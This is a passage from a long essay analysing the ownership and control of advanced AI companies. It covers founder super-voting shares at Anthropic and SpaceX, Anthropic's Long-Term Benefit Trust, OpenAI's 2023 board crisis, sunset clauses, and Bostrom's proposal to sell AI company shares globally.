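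A 15% gap that lasts half a century seems unlikely, at least in an economy like today's. Trammell and Patel report that the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which shows that size can help. But a group with a fifth of the world's wealth would soon run out of small, fast-growing companies to buy. Its members would also have to keep saving together for decades, and early stakeholders of rival companies have no particular reason to act as one group.

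Founders who want their wealth to compound safely for fifty years also need to spread it over many investments, since a fortune in a single company can vanish if that company fails. But to keep control of their company, they have to hold on to its shares. Super-voting shares largely remove this conflict, because they let a founder diversify without losing control.

A single company could grow faster than any portfolio. 80,000 Hours says the leading AI developer might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a monopoly on the best AI and kept growing faster than everyone else. A company that began with 1% of the world's resources and doubled in size relative to the rest each year would have 99% in just over thirteen years. The monopoly is doubtful, since competitors might catch up or governments might intervene, and 80,000 Hours itself says that many complications make this outcome less likely.

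### From wealth to political power

Wealth would still have to turn into power over other people, and L Rudolf L gives a reason to expect that it would. Since the Industrial Revolution, governments have had a selfish interest in educated, healthy and reasonably free citizens, because such people make a country rich and strong. Citizens could also strike. If AI did the work and fought the wars, a government could neglect its people without becoming weaker, and it would have to please the companies that supplied the AI. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, its financial interest in ordinary people would disappear even if it still held elections.

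Rich people can also buy influence in familiar ways. The start-up investor Paul Graham, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital*, says he can no longer claim that technology billionaires don't tilt elections, pay for pardons or buy up the news media, though he still thinks most of them don't.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think the fear that governments will abandon people without economic value may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour earns little, including disabled people and especially the elderly. This is good evidence that governments don't support people only for their output, but weaker evidence about a world where hardly anyone works, because today's taxpayers expect to be old themselves and the elderly have working relatives who vote. Countries would also differ, because only about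 13% of people live in liberal democracies by L Rudolf L's estimate, and people elsewhere have fewer ways to insist on a share.

### Why the advantage might last

Great fortunes have usually shrunk eventually, and rulers have always died. The argument for permanence is that advanced AI could remove most of the causes. Capital would no longer become less profitable as it accumulated. New entrepreneurs would no longer overtake existing fortunes, because investors could pay for AI systems to start the new companies and keep the proceeds themselves. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because the underused labour that attracts investment to them today would no longer do so.

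Heirs could still waste their inheritance, but Trammell and Patel think that a family that did so could never recover, and that founders would therefore try harder to restrict what their descendants can do with the money. Trusts can already pay heirs an income while preventing them from spending the rest, and AI systems might follow such instructions more faithfully than human trustees do. Founders might also live much longer. Charitable foundations could grow indefinitely too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if those assets earned many times that.

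L Rudolf L cites the book *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every large past reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. An AI-powered government might prevent revolutions, since its opponents would have no labour to withdraw and no soldiers to win over. According to 80,000 Hours, AI systems might also keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and if one power ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could bring it down.

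Powerful people have expected permanence before. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay mentions Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists, who all lost their positions as technology changed. The comparison is fair, but it can't settle the matter, because the argument is that AI would remove the processes that brought those people down. Another objection from the same discussion seems stronger to me only because it includes a mechanism. According to this objection, when labour stops being scarce, something else becomes the bottleneck, and whoever owns that will gain at the expense of today's rich. If energy or minerals become the scarce input, shares in an AI developer might be the wrong thing to own.

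Politics could also keep early ownership from becoming lasting power. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy survives, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working. But they worry that owners would move their capital abroad faster than governments could agree on a common tax. All of this assumes that courts and governments will keep respecting property on such a scale, which Mowshowitz doubts.

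### Three different harms

People who discuss these dangers often conflate three harms: a seizure of power, an unequal distribution of wealth, and a future that reflects the values of very few people. Each can happen without the others, and they need different remedies.

In a seizure of power, a few people escape the laws and institutions that restrain them, and the danger is tyranny. 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge, with unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and it suspects that people willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits. The person who seizes power might be a general or a president who owns no shares. Equal ownership of AI companies would not by itself stop such a person, but audits for secret loyalties or AI systems that refuse illegal orders might.

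An unequal distribution of wealth could arise legally, and most people might still live well. L Rudolf L calculates that once American billionaires' fortunes had doubled sixteen times, they could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 by giving away 1% of their wealth. L Rudolf L's best case is something like a richer, more unequal Norway, where nobody is poor but hardly anybody can change their position. Mowshowitz would be content with a long, comfortable life even if other people owned galaxies, but Patel would not, and thinks inequality on that scale is hard to justify however rich everyone is. They disagree about whether relative wealth matters in itself, which no economic forecast can resolve. Mowshowitz does accept one practical reason to fear inequality, that it leads to power.

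The third harm could occur even if the owners were kind and obeyed the law. If a few people decided how humanity used its new wealth, or who settled other planets, their tastes and moral mistakes could shape the future for a very long time. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent. It concedes that powerful people might reflect more carefully than the public would, but they would still draw on a narrow range of experience, and nobody could overrule them if they were wrong.

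Paying everyone an equal dividend from AI companies would reduce income inequality, but whoever kept the votes would still direct the companies. Trammell and Ho distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it, and they suggest that concentrated control might endanger the rest of society even if everyone received a generous income. Similarly, a founder who gives a fortune to a foundation becomes less rich, but if the foundation saves most of the money for a century and follows the founder's instructions, the founder's values may have more influence than if the heirs had spent the money.

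## The case for leaving founders in control

Founders who want to keep control of AI companies rarely deny that somebody will have great power over the technology, but they argue that this power is safer with them. They say that shareholders would demand speed and profit, and that a careless buyer could take over a company whose votes are spread among many shareholders. They also argue that a promise to put safety first means little unless the people who make it have enough control to keep it when doing so becomes expensive.

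### The founders' own reasons

Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote the best-known defence of founder control in a letter to investors in Google's 2004 prospectus. They explained that new shareholders would share fully in Google's financial future but have little influence over its strategy. Investors, they wrote, were betting on the team, and especially on the two of them. They compared managers who chase short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour, and they promised to fund projects with a one in ten chance of earning a billion dollars. They also acknowledged that their extra votes would make Google harder to take over.

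Elon Musk has given similar reasons. In 2013 he told SpaceX's staff that he worried about going public before the company had a working transport system to Mars, because public shareholders might make that goal less likely. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. On a call with investors in October 2025, he said he didn't want to build a "robot army" at Tesla and then lose his job because shareholders had followed the advice of proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote. But both times he discussed Tesla, he also said that shareholders should still be able to overrule him, and on the call he gave the example of his going insane. SpaceX's shareholders can't overrule him, since he has 82.4% of the votes there, so he has too much control of SpaceX by the standard he set for Tesla.

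Anthropic's prospectus calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. It warns investors that the company's structure may lead to decisions that hurt them financially, even in the long term. As an example of a sacrifice already made, it says Anthropic chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted by Hindustan Times.

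Anthropic had set out a fuller theory three years earlier in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The theory is based on externalities, which are a transaction's costs or benefits to people who never agreed to it. The general public, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company. The larger the externalities, the less reason there is to expect a board that answers only to shareholders to serve everyone else. Anthropic thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before. Its status as a public benefit corporation allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to consider those interests, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

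This is a good argument against leaving everything to shareholders, but Anthropic made it in support of an independent trust. The founders don't represent the public either. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special share, and a later draft added one. To justify that share, Anthropic must also argue that these seven people will look after everyone else's interests better than shareholders would.

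### Would shareholders make AI companies less careful?

Outside shareholders sometimes want more caution than the founder does. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them, and Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal they made. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

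Google's record is a test of its founders' letter, which also promised "Don't be evil". The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik calls that promise largely wishful in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Within eight years of the listing, American regulators had twice accused Google of violating users' privacy, and in the second case it paid a then-record $22.5 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing. In 2025 it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Page and Brin held a majority of the votes throughout, so outside shareholders could not have forced any of this on them.

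Voting control also doesn't protect founders from other kinds of commercial pressure. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $500 billion on chips and data centres, by Hiltzik's count, including $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary. It must pay most of this whether or not it uses the capacity, so it needs a lot of revenue even if shareholders can't press for it. However, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on in mid-2026, according to thezvi, and its listing raised another $79 billion.

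Competition may put more pressure on the company than either shareholders or suppliers do. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow the pace of AI development only if the whole industry does, and that it must use AI to improve its AI or lose to its rivals. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary. If Mowshowitz is right, founder control removes pressure from shareholders but not the strongest pressure, which comes from rivals.

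### Takeovers and the price of caution

Twitter is a good example of why people fear takeovers. It had one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Its board at first tried to block Musk's approach in April 2022, but accepted his offer of about $44 billion less than two weeks later. Shareholders approved the sale, and Musk, now the single owner, changed the company's staff and rules as he liked.

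Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so few buyers could afford it, though another giant company could pay with its own shares. Investors who want influence need far less money. In 2021 the small fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because large fund managers supported it. It wanted Exxon to take climate change more seriously, so people with public-spirited aims can use this route too.

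But Anthropic doesn't need its founders' special share to stop an ordinary takeover, because the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could block one. If the founders' share expires, the board will switch to staggered elections, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a defence once popular against hostile bids. Before the listing, however, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust, according to Fortune (2026), so a buyer with enough shares could have abolished it first and then taken over the company. If the founders' 50.1% counts in such a vote, nobody can now abolish the Trust without their support.

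Founders can "bear the cost" of safety only in part, because other shareholders would pay most of it. Suppose that delaying a model lowers Anthropic's value by $100 billion. Each founder owns at most 3.2% of the company and so would lose at most $3.2 billion. A founder who had already given 80% of that stake to charity would lose at most $640 million. Founders with control can therefore impose most of the cost of caution on other shareholders, who bought their shares after a clear warning.

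Anthropic gave up image generation and limited access to its powerful Mythos Preview model before the founders' special share existed. Its record is therefore some evidence about the founders but little evidence about the share.

### Research on super-voting shares

The standard American study of dual-class companies is *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick. It uses a nearly complete list of these companies from 1995 to 2002, when they made up about 6% of all listed companies. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and a claim on about 40% of the profits. Investors valued companies more highly relative to their assets when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less highly when insiders had more votes.

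The votes may not have caused the lower values, because founders of certain kinds of companies might be more likely to insist on control. The study therefore also used features that predict dual-class shares but should have little direct effect on value, such as whether a company is named after a person. The estimates stayed about the same size but became less statistically certain.

Later research suggests that a company's age makes a large difference. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that investors valued dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones when they went public, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019). As dual-class companies aged, they also fell behind single-class ones in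 profit margins, innovation and labour productivity.

Founders' vision may be most valuable early on, or investors may be too optimistic about fashionable young companies and later correct themselves. Both explanations fit the valuations, but the decline in productivity fits the first better.

Share returns offer more support for founder control. In the three years after listing, dual-class technology companies returned about 19 percentage points more than similar shares, while those with one class of shares returned 2.4 points less, according to Jay Ritter's figures since 1980, cited in Lichtenberg. But three years is too short to show any later decline, and the companies that investors most want to own are also the ones whose founders can insist on extra votes. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (Aggarwal et al., 2022) attributes the growth of founder control to this bargaining power,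 which increased as private capital became easier to find.

These studies all measure outcomes for shareholders or the business. A founder who refuses to release a dangerous model might lower the share price and make everyone safer, but that decision would count as a failure in a study of valuations. Google promised investors better long-term results, so the research is a fair test of its argument, but it is a poor test of Anthropic's because Anthropic warns investors that they might lose money.

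### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder, as chief executive, but they could not keep him out. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors chose their own successors. They had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Investors had no votes, so they could not overrule the dismissal. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

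Altman was back within five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected to sell equity soon in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put that money at risk. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Of the four directors who had voted against Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

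OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement or keep money and computing power flowing. It also never gave the staff a detailed explanation, which might have won some of them over. It isn't clear that the dispute was mainly about safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, but Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

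Supporters of founder control can reasonably conclude that outside directors are too weak to hold a costly position on their own. But the person who defeated them was a co-founder, and with voting rights like Musk's he could have prevented his dismissal. The crisis therefore shows that independent checks on founders can fail, which is as much a reason to strengthen those checks as to trust founders.

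Founders who tried to slow down could face a similar revolt. If Anthropic's founders stopped training new models for a year, their votes could not stop employees from joining a rival. The founders would probably fare better than OpenAI's directors did, since they have led their staff for years and people who share their concerns are more likely to have joined the company. But nobody has tested this with a decision that would cost employees much of their wealth.

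### Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust restrain Anthropic's founders?

After Altman's return, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, according to Time. A spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust would have no power to remove the chief executive, even after it had chosen most of the board. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the Trust's design, thought a repeat was possible.

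The spokesperson and Hadfield can both be right. The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it chooses four of the seven directors, and they could. The idea that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen at Anthropic reassures investors, but it should worry anyone who relies on the Trust for safety. If it's true, nobody could remove the founders for neglecting safety.

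The way trustees get their jobs also limits their independence. Anthropic's board chose the original five in 2023, after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. They have no financial stake in the company, but a trustee who annoyed the others could lose the seat within a year.

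Turnover has been high. By the time Anthropic listed, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remained of the original five, and one seat was empty. Cuéllar, a former judge appointed for his experience of law and government, had already left. Those who left also included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND.

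Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, argued before the listing that the remaining trustees knew a lot about foreign policy and economics but less about how people might lose control of AI. He noted a partial exception in Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who had endorsed a book arguing that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, has advised the government on national security but isn't an alignment specialist either.

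Kingston also found it hard to tell whether the Trust had chosen most of the board. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had, but he suspects the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as one of the Trust's directors. Another of those directors, Jay Kreps, left in May, and by Kingston's count the Trust had then chosen three of the six remaining directors. The rules have been clearer since the listing, because shareholders now elect both Amodeis.

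Anthropic responds to such criticism by calling the Trust an experiment. In 2023 it said it wasn't ready to recommend the design to others. It wanted the Trust to concentrate on questions of extreme risk, such as whether the company tests future models for catastrophic dangers, and to stay out of daily business. It also defended the rule that let a large majority of shareholders change the Trust without the Trust's consent. It argued that a new structure might contain mistakes, and that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

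These are sensible reasons for caution about an untested body, but they were stronger in 2023, when the Trust chose one of five directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees also decided the outcome at OpenAI, where they took the chief executive's side. Hiltzik says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders and the Trust's directors tried to act.

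### One person, seven people or a trust

The stewardship argument depends on who the steward is. Musk can act quickly and keep to an unpopular plan for decades, but nobody at SpaceX can replace him if his judgment fails. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree.

A simple model shows how much that might help. Suppose each founder has a probability *p* of supporting a reckless decision, and they judge independently. The chance that at least four of seven support it is

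Σ C(7, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(7 − *j*), for *j* from 4 to 7,

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from seven. With *p* at 20%, the answer is 3.3%, compared with 20% if one person decides. If only three founders remain and two must agree, it rises to 10.4%.

Founders this close probably don't decide independently. If all seven think alike on half of such decisions, the chance is about 12%. If they always think alike, it is 20%, and the group is no safer than one person.

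The same arithmetic can also make a courageous decision less likely. If each of the seven founders independently had a 20% chance of supporting a very expensive pause, a majority would approve it only 3.3% of the time. Voting makes the outcome most founders already favour more likely, so it protects the public only if most of them are already careful.

Trustees don't have the founders' financial stake in the company or their attachment to its plans, so they are less likely to share the founders' mistakes. But they also know less about what happens inside the company, and few employees would resign with them. An independent trust is probably better at refusing a dangerous proposal that reaches the board than at discovering one the founders haven't mentioned.

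### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is a compromise that lets founders keep control while their vision is most valuable and lose it later. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel pointed out that Snap's founders were 26 and 28 when it went public and could control it for fifty years. By then they might be poor leaders but would still have personal reasons to stay. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that extra votes expire after, say, ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend them. In 2018 CII, the association of large investors that objected to SpaceX's shares, asked American stock exchanges to require a seven-year limit.

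Some evidence supports time limits on founders' extra votes. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the SEC, examined 157 dual-class companies that had gone public over about fifteen years. Companies with permanent extra votes and those with sunset clauses had similar valuations at first, but after seven years the permanent group traded at a large discount to the other. Founders who accept an expiry date may differ in other ways, so the clause may not explain the whole gap.

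In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon criticize ending a founder's control on a fixed date, because nobody can know at the time of listing when a founder will stop being useful, and a controller about to lose power might be tempted to exploit it while it lasts. They prefer to end control after events such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of the founder's shares. Founders can get around some of these triggers. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders one non-voting share for each share they owned. Zuckerberg could then sell half of his economic stake by selling all of his new shares, without losing a vote. A shareholder has already challenged the plan in court, according to The Legal 500.

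SpaceX has set no expiry date for founder control, and Anthropic's sunset clause takes effect only if five of its seven founders leave. Even if five Anthropic founders had resigned on 19 November 2026, the day the company listed, the 90-day wait and 450-day transition would have kept the special share in force until May 2028. In 2025 Anthropic told the American government that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, the clause will almost certainly take effect too late to matter.

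A seven-year limit would have ended both companies' special votes in 2033. That would be soon enough if AI can't do every human task until 2047, the median forecast in the survey cited earlier. But AI could transform the economy well before then, and on Anthropic's timetable seven years is too long. A limit short enough to be safe on every forecast would have to take effect almost immediately, leaving the founders almost no time in control.

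At an ordinary company, a sunset clause on founder control can satisfy both people who trust the founder and people who don't, because the founder's value declines gradually. At a transformative AI company, the disagreement goes deeper than the number of years, because people who trust the founders want them in charge when AI becomes most dangerous, while people who distrust them want their control to end before then.

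A charter could instead end the founders' special votes when the company's AI reaches a particular level of ability. The founders would then have a strong reason to deny that it had reached that level, so somebody else would have to decide. OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had done so. A panel that could end founders' control would also need the right to inspect models before their release, since the founders could otherwise delay the decision by keeping their best system secret.

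## The case for selling shares to the whole world

Selling shares is the easiest way to spread ownership of AI companies, because the sellers agree to it and get paid. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including those of rival countries. Bostrom isn't strongly committed to this model and mainly wants people to compare it with the alternatives. He also thinks the world already roughly follows it, so his proposal is partly a warning against moving further away from it, above all by nationalizing the companies.

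### What the model requires

The company would list on a stock exchange and set up its first share sale so that a wide range of people could buy. It could be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation. Bostrom wants it to have stronger governance than most large companies, with a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight. Ideally, nonprofits that exist to benefit all of humanity would also own a significant part of it.

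The host government would keep most of its usual powers. It could set safety standards, stop the company from releasing a dangerous product, halt work on more advanced models and vet technical staff. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Governments could buy shares but wouldn't have to, because private investors and existing pension funds could supply the money.

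Bostrom's fullest example is a single American company called AGI Corp. It has three classes of shares, all with a claim on profits. Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares, while only citizens of countries that agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two. Founders and other key parties could receive Class C shares. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy much of the company, with each country perhaps limited to 20%.

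Bostrom chose these numbers of votes only as an illustration, but they show how little the model guarantees about control. If all other shares carried one vote, people with thousand-vote shares would need to own only 0.1% of the company to hold a majority of the votes, compared with 9.1% if their shares carried ten votes. Bostrom says that votes as well as profits should ideally be widely distributed, but he also credits Alphabet and Meta, which their founders control, with providing some of the model's benefits.

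In the AGI Corp example, the government helps the company get far ahead, perhaps by offering subsidies, restricting competitors' access to chips and letting AGI Corp buy its rivals. Bostrom also describes a version with several competing companies, and he doesn't choose between the two. A company with a large lead could pause to make its AI safer, whereas one with close competitors might lose the race if it paused. But a large lead would also make whoever controlled AGI Corp much more powerful, so how widely the company spreads its votes matters far more in the single-company version.

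### How foreign shareholders would keep what they bought

A foreign investor needs some reason to believe that the United States won't take the shares once they become very valuable. Bostrom thinks AI companies would be tempting targets for seizure because they might earn huge profits and become central to national security while employing few people who would defend them.

He suggests several protections. Political leaders could pledge to respect the company's property and write those pledges into laws and treaties. The company could put data centres in several countries and own some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, so that a government that seized its assets at home wouldn't get everything. More drastically, a group of countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and American data centres would run only as long as enough of those countries kept sending signed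 approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, it would take six countries to shut the data centres down. An American government seems very unlikely to accept this for technology that its armed forces rely on.

Ordinary property law is a more realistic protection, and a later version of Bostrom's paper argues that it is safer than a treaty. In 1944 the United States agreed to continue its cooperation with Britain on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended the arrangement in 1946, and Britain had to develop nuclear weapons again at great expense. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, which leaves the other country no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Rich and powerful Americans who owned the same shares would also have a reason to oppose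 expropriation.

This is a good argument for normal times, but most of the exceptions Bostrom lists are emergencies. The US government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold during the Great Depression, and it has frozen or seized foreigners' assets in national security crises. A race with China to build AGI could easily count as another emergency.

Property law also protects foreign investors' money better than their votes. Bostrom notes that the United States can already restrict foreign investors' voting rights and access to information at defence contractors. A Chinese fund with 20% of AGI Corp might therefore keep its dividends but lose its influence. That would undermine what the model offers rival countries, which Bostrom hopes would be less desperate to compete with the company if they had a say in it.

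*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, reports that critics doubt the American government can make credible promises at all. Bostrom replies that investors still want American bonds and other financial assets, which suggests that they trust the country to honour financial commitments. But this evidence is limited, because a default on government bonds would hurt millions of American savers, while a law that took away foreigners' votes in an AI company would do Americans very little harm.

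Critics also point out that China limits foreign investment and exerts a lot of control over its companies. Bostrom answers that this makes a Chinese version of the model less likely but no less desirable.

### Why not a government project?

An American state-run project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people, even though it sounds more democratic than a company. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, on which 1 means that one person owns everything. He puts the coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. It would be about 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. By this measure, open investment is unequal but less so than nationalization.

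Bostrom's comparison assumes that people would own AI companies in roughly the same pattern as they own shares in general, which isn't true of SpaceX. Suppose one person owns a fraction *s* of a company and the rest of the world's holdings in it have a Gini coefficient of *G*. The overall coefficient is then

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *G*).

Musk owns about 40% of SpaceX, not counting his conditional shares. Even if the rest were spread as widely as shares in general, the coefficient for ownership would be 0.94 or 0.95, almost as high as for a national project. Musk has 82.4% of the votes, so the coefficient for votes would be at least 0.98. Bostrom's argument therefore works for an ideal version of his model, but it doesn't show that a company like SpaceX is more inclusive than a government project.

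The coefficient also doesn't show who gains. A German with savings would do better under open investment, while the many Americans who own no shares would do better under a national project that gave every citizen an equal stake. Taxes on the company's profits would help people without shares in either case, but Bostrom accepts that most of the revenue would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

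An international body could in principle include everyone. Bostrom considers as precedents CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. He thinks an AGI project on either model would take a long time to negotiate, need a lot of public money and threaten the profits of existing AI companies, which would resist it. Unlike CERN, which had little need for secrecy, the project would also have to stop staff from all over the world from stealing its models. An open company needs no treaty, and investors are already paying for it.

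Replying to critics on LessWrong, Bostrom adds that under his model a company can refuse to build a system it considers too dangerous, and the government can also forbid it, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. A company's refusal does less good if its competitors would build the same system anyway. If a founder controls the company, the decision to refuse also depends on that founder's judgment.

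Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively concludes instead that an international project is the best of the feasible options. Such a project is more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly on AGI, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. But it could also lead to abuse of power and less innovation. Bostrom's case is strongest if AGI is only a few years away, because governments probably couldn't negotiate an international project by then. If they have decades, his argument from convenience is much weaker.

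### Should early stakeholders keep their gains?

The sharpest disagreement on LessWrong was about people who already own shares. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that founders and early investors had increased the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. As Algon summarized it, Dai objected that the model rewards them for this. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to encourage another AI developer. He found it hard to accept a plan that seemed to legitimize giving early stakeholders extra influence over the future, or extremely high returns if they sold. He also criticized the paper for not discussing this.

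Bostrom replied that these people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He said critics could express disapproval by praising them less, and governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily, as long as the rates didn't approach 100%. As an example, he suggested an extra 10% on income or capital gains above $1 trillion.

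That tax would change very little. Someone with a gain of $2 trillion would pay an extra $100 billion, or 5% of the gain. Musk's SpaceX shares were worth less than $1 trillion at the offer price, so he would pay nothing extra even if he sold them all. Bostrom meant the figures only as an illustration, and a country could set a lower threshold or a higher rate. Still, a government could conclude from his model that it should avoid confiscation, but not how much redistribution is fair, which was Dai's question.

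Another commenter on Bostrom's paper thought open investment could work, but only if regulators made sure that most of the money went into safety research instead of enriching the owners. Existing holders' shares would also have to be "massively diluted or redistributed", so that a few early stakeholders didn't hold most of the votes.

Selling new shares at the market price can dilute early stakeholders' voting power without reducing their wealth, whereas redistributing shares reduces both. Suppose early stakeholders own 40% of a company worth $1 trillion, so their shares are worth $400 billion. The company then doubles its number of shares. If it sells the new ones at the market price, it receives $1 trillion in cash and is worth $2 trillion. The early stakeholders own 20% of that, which is still $400 billion. If it gives the new shares to the public instead, the company is still worth $1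 trillion and their 20% is worth $200 billion. If every share carries one vote, their voting power falls from 40% to 20% either way.

Selling new shares would therefore meet the commenter's condition at an ordinary company without costing early stakeholders anything. But if early stakeholders held ten-vote shares, they would still have 71% of the votes after the company doubled its shares, and new shares can't dilute the special vote of Anthropic's founders. At companies like these, meeting the condition would require changing voting rights, which would need the founders' consent unless a law overrode them.

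The condition seems right to me if the aim is to spread control, because without it the public could buy most of the shares and still have no say in decisions. But it would remove one of the main advantages of Bostrom's model. He expects AI companies and their investors to accept open investment because it doesn't take their property, and they would have much less reason to accept a version that took away their votes.

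A third commenter pointed out that the people who run a company can use it for their own benefit even when it has many shareholders. The builders of a superintelligence, for example, might make it favour them over the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of nonprofits also misuse their positions, so the objection counts against his model only if companies are worse. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a government project, but it doesn't help a small shareholder who bought shares hoping for some influence.

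### What a sale leaves unchanged

Anyone who sells a share gets its current price. Selling shares therefore spreads later gains, but it leaves the sellers with the wealth they already have and gives nothing to people who can't afford to buy. The table shows what happens if the company later grows tenfold and issues no more shares.

| Person | At the sale | After tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no savings | $0 | $0 |
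| Buyer with $100 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Buyer with $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Early stakeholder who sold $1 billion of shares and kept the cash | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Early stakeholder who kept $1 billion of shares | $1 billion | $10 billion |

If the shares rise tenfold, a $100 investment becomes $1,000 and a $1 million investment becomes $10 million. The richer buyer still has 10,000 times as much, and the gap between them grows from about $1 million to about $10 million. If the company then paid 4% a year in dividends, the small buyer would receive $40 a year and the large one $400,000. Replacing a $40,000 salary would have required an investment of $100,000. An early stakeholder who sold would miss the later growth if they kept the proceeds in cash, but a founder who used them to buy shares in a rival that also grew tenfold would end up as rich as one who never sold.

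Even these buyers were lucky. If most investors expected the company to grow tenfold, they would bid up its price immediately, and later buyers would earn a much more ordinary return. Anthropic's value rose about 2,000-fold between the funding round that Dai declined and its first day on the stock market, although dilution made the gain per share smaller. Another 2,000-fold rise would make Anthropic worth $4 quadrillion, about eight times the estimate of all the world's wealth cited earlier.

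Shares could still be useful as insurance. If AI made someone's work worthless, it might also make AI companies much more valuable, so the shares would be worth most when their owner needed the money. This is a good reason for workers with savings to buy some, but the people who most need this insurance can afford few shares.

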